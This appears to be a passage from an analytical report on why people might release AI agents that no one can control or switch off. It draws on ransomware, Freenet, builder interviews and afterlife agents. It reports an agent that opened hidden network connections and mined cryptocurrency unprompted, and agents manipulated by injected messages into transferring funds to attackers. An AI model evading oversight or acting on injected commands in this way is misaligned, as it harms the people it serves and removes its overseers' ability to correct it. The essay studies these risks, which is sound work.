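The ransomware gang LockBit shows how profitable keeping control of a criminal operation can be. In May 2024 the US Justice Department charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, with creating and running LockBit. It alleges that he took a fifth of each ransom and received at least $100 million. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and the United States has offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. Keeping control didn't make the business safe, because police seized LockBit's servers three months before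 the charges. By then, however, he had allegedly been paid for years.

A ransomware gang also needs some control over its agent. Somebody has to negotiate the price and provide the key that unlocks the victim's files, and victims won't pay a gang known for not providing the key. An agent might handle this by itself, but a gang that can correct the agent's mistakes will probably earn more.

A criminal who relies on a government's protection may have to stay in his home country for life, and can lose the protection if the government finds it useful to give him up. At the request of the United States, Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, a Russian who helped run the cryptocurrency exchange BTC-e, while he was on holiday in Greece in 2017. He pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy in 2024 and returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange the next year.

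Not every criminal can move to such a country. Those who can't might keep control secretly, sell their tools to other criminals, or run an agent for a few weeks and then delete it, which requires control. So for ordinary fraud and extortion, criminals have several alternatives to giving up control that let them keep more of the money and fix mistakes.

Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to turn to crime because it can pay better than gig work. In Hyperdimensional, he gives the example of an agent that searches large collections of data for secrets that people would pay to keep hidden. But this doesn't show that human criminals will release such agents, because an agent that keeps the money to pay for its computers doesn't enrich the person who launched it.

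The evidence about criminals is mostly indirect. Fraudsters use smart contracts, ransomware gangs make a great deal of money while keeping control, and people have created betting markets that could reward murder, but none of this directly shows whether a criminal would give up control of an AI agent. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that criminals don't do this, since the most successful cases would be the hardest to find.

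### Freenet and the author who could not censor it

Freenet is a good precedent for people who care about an activity more than its proceeds. Ian Clarke designed it in 1999 as a student at the University of Edinburgh and released the software the following year. He wanted a network on which nobody, including himself, could censor information.

Each Freenet user contributes some disk space. The software encrypts files and spreads them among the users' machines, so owners can't easily tell what their machines are storing. A request for a file passes from machine to machine, and machines along the way may keep a copy of the file they deliver. Requesting a file to see whether it still exists may therefore help spread it. Freenet has no command for deleting a file, but files that nobody requests gradually disappear as newer ones take up the space.

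Clarke used his own name, so he wasn't relying on anonymity. But he had given up the power to delete files, so a court or a gangster had nothing to gain by pressuring him to remove one, and users didn't have to trust him to resist. Besides lowering *p*, giving up control made the network more valuable to the people he wanted to help.

Giving up control also meant that Clarke could not remove anything he found repugnant. Freenet's supporters accepted this in advance and argued that society should not lose free communication because a few people would abuse it. Some people did use the network to share images of child sexual abuse. Police in the United States eventually identified some of them by running their own machines on the network and analysing the requests that reached them, but could not take the files down.

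Clarke and the other developers kept one important kind of influence, since they could publish new versions of the software and users could choose whether to install them. This let Clarke correct faults in the program for more than twenty years without having the power to censor the original network, which is now called Hyphanet. (Clarke has given the name Freenet to a newer project.) Someone who launches an ownerless agent would find it harder to fix faults without keeping control, because an agent's program largely determines what it does, and anyone who can replace the program can usually override the agent.

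### What the builders of such agents want

Hu and colleagues asked 13 people with experience deploying decentralized agents why they build them. Five were developers, two were researchers, and six were founders, managers or other builders. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The team also studied ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 conference on agents and Ethereum. The speakers included Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders.

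The main motive found in the interviews was distrust of people. One developer said that AIs don't trick people as humans do. Another said investors could be confident that nobody would suddenly sell an agent's tokens, because only the agent held the keys. Some interviewees valued the public record of an agent's votes and payments, which lets anyone check whether the agent did what it promised. The creator of a blockchain social app valued the convenience of an agent that can carry out a group's decision in the middle of the night without anyone having to get up and sign a transaction.

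Commercial and ideological motives overlap. A founder who believes that people are less trustworthy than machines may also attract more deposits by giving up the keys. If he keeps a fee, he can act on his belief and still make money. This works only for a lawful business, because a criminal who needs to hide his involvement can't collect a fee openly.

The interviewees were also worried about what they were building. At Spore.fun, attackers had sent an agent messages about somebody else's token until it treated the token as its own. An agent on the social app posted content that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. One developer compared the danger to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". The interviewees disagreed about who would be liable. One group had not issued its agent's token, but assumed it was legally responsible for whatever the agent did because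 it controlled the machines that kept the agent running.

Many of the developers wanted some way to intervene. One suggested human counsellors who could veto risky actions. Another had built an automatic stop into Spore.fun that would shut down an agent if its market value fell for two weeks. Buterin said in his talk that he wanted AI to be the engine and humans to keep the steering wheel. Hu and colleagues point out that an off switch brings back the human control these agents were supposed to remove. They also found that developers had not foreseen many of the problems before launching their agents.

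The researchers emailed developers they knew of and then asked them to suggest others, so the interviewees may share friends and opinions. Developers who value their privacy were hard to reach, and a person planning to release an agent without any safeguards might well refuse an interview. The study gives good evidence that some builders see moral or practical value in agents that no human controls, but it doesn't show how common that view is. Several interviewees would apparently not have gone as far as an agent that nobody could switch off.

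### People who intend to release one

The most direct evidence of intent is Ball's report in Hyperdimensional that people have told him they plan to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. He gives two motives, performance art and a conviction that computation can't be unsafe, and neither depends on getting any money back. Some of these people are well-resourced, so they may be able to pay an agent's bills for years even if it earns nothing.

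Ball doesn't say how many people he met, what they had built or when they planned to act. People also announce projects they never finish, particularly projects meant to impress. Still, these people told a well-known writer on AI policy about their plans, which suggests that they were not very afraid of punishment. They may believe that releasing an agent is legal, and in many places it may be. Ball thinks it could one day become a crime, and if *L* is close to zero for now, the prospect of a law gives them a reason to act soon.

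The evidence is weaker for violent ideologues. *When AI Agents Recruit*, a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that a lone extremist using an agent to win converts online is no longer just a theoretical possibility. But its proposals are meant to delay such agents, which implies that none have appeared yet. An extremist might value an agent that kept recruiting after his arrest, but he would be leaving his movement's reputation to a program that police and rival groups could try to manipulate.

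Some people would give up control of an agent because they expect to be dead when it acts. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a website where people design an agent to carry out their wishes after death, and no relative or court can override it. An AI interviewer asks what the agent may say, what it may spend and when it should stop. Users can return to change their answers and test a simulation of the agent. The project is a work of speculative design, and nobody has activated an agent.

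One participant wanted an agent to keep improving their social media photographs forever, so as not to "look worse dead than I did alive". Another hoped that grandchildren would send cryptocurrency as an offering to an ancestor's agent, which could spend it on its own upkeep. A third, from a Christian background, asked whether their fate in the afterlife could improve if an agent kept repaying people for an old wrong.

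People who launch an agent to act after their death won't be alive to go to prison or spend the proceeds, so almost all that is left for them to weigh is the value of what the agent does. They also gain protection from executors who disobey them. Hu and Long mention Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod instead published them, including *The Trial*, whereas a reliable agent would have burned them.

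Hu and Long's four observations are early and come from people answering questions about an imaginary service. Botao Amber Hu also worked on the interview study and on much of the other research on sovereign agents, so the sources are not fully independent. Even so, the evidence for launchers who value the activity itself is somewhat better than that for profit-seeking criminals. It includes a working network whose author gave up the power to censor, and statements by people who want something similar from agents.

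### Losing the power to correct the agent

Someone who launches an agent and gives up control of it can't correct it if it makes mistakes, somebody manipulates it or it turns against the cause it was meant to serve. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, learned something like this in November 1988, when he released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He meant it to spread without doing much harm. The program checked each new machine for a running copy of itself and usually quit if it found one. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking a running copy, so he made the program install itself anyway one time in seven.

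Morris's program copied itself far too often, and the copies piled up until machines across the country slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help. Morris had no way to recall the program, and the damage came from a feature he had added to make it harder to stop. A court later convicted him and sentenced him to three years' probation, community service and a fine.

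AI agents also make other kinds of mistakes. Marino and Juels describe Lobstar Wilde, an agent that tried to send someone a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 worth of ether to an attacker who had inserted a command. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and started mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. The researchers were watching the agent and could intervene.

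Mistakes like these mostly lower *G* for a profit-seeker, but they can make it negative for an ideologue. Suppose the activist built her agent to defend a persecuted minority, and opponents manipulate it into publishing the names of people in hiding. If she had kept control, she could switch it off and lose only its future work, but now she can't stop it from harming the people she wanted to protect.

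The earlier illustration can show how large this risk must be to make keeping control the better choice, if an activist who keeps control would notice at once when the agent turned against her cause and stop it before it did any harm. If an agent she can't stop would do 100 units of harm, giving up control remains the better choice as long as the chance of its turning is below about 42%. If it would do 500 units of harm, the limit is about 8%. For an agent with a 2% chance of turning each year, the cumulative chance would pass 8% in the fifth year, and people who want an agent to last forever are planning for much longer than that.

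An ideologue's agent may also attract more attempts at manipulation than a criminal's. Thieves attack an agent for its money, but political opponents may attack one that has none. If they succeed, the agent will spread their message to the original supporters, who trust it, and nobody will be able to stop it.

A launcher can reduce the danger before giving up control by testing the agent for longer, limiting what it can do or setting a date on which it will stop. An agent that stops after a year can do damage only during that year, and nobody has to keep control of it for the stop to work. An artist might accept an end date, since performances usually end, but someone who wants an agent to preserve banned books or pray for the dead would be giving up much of what they wanted.
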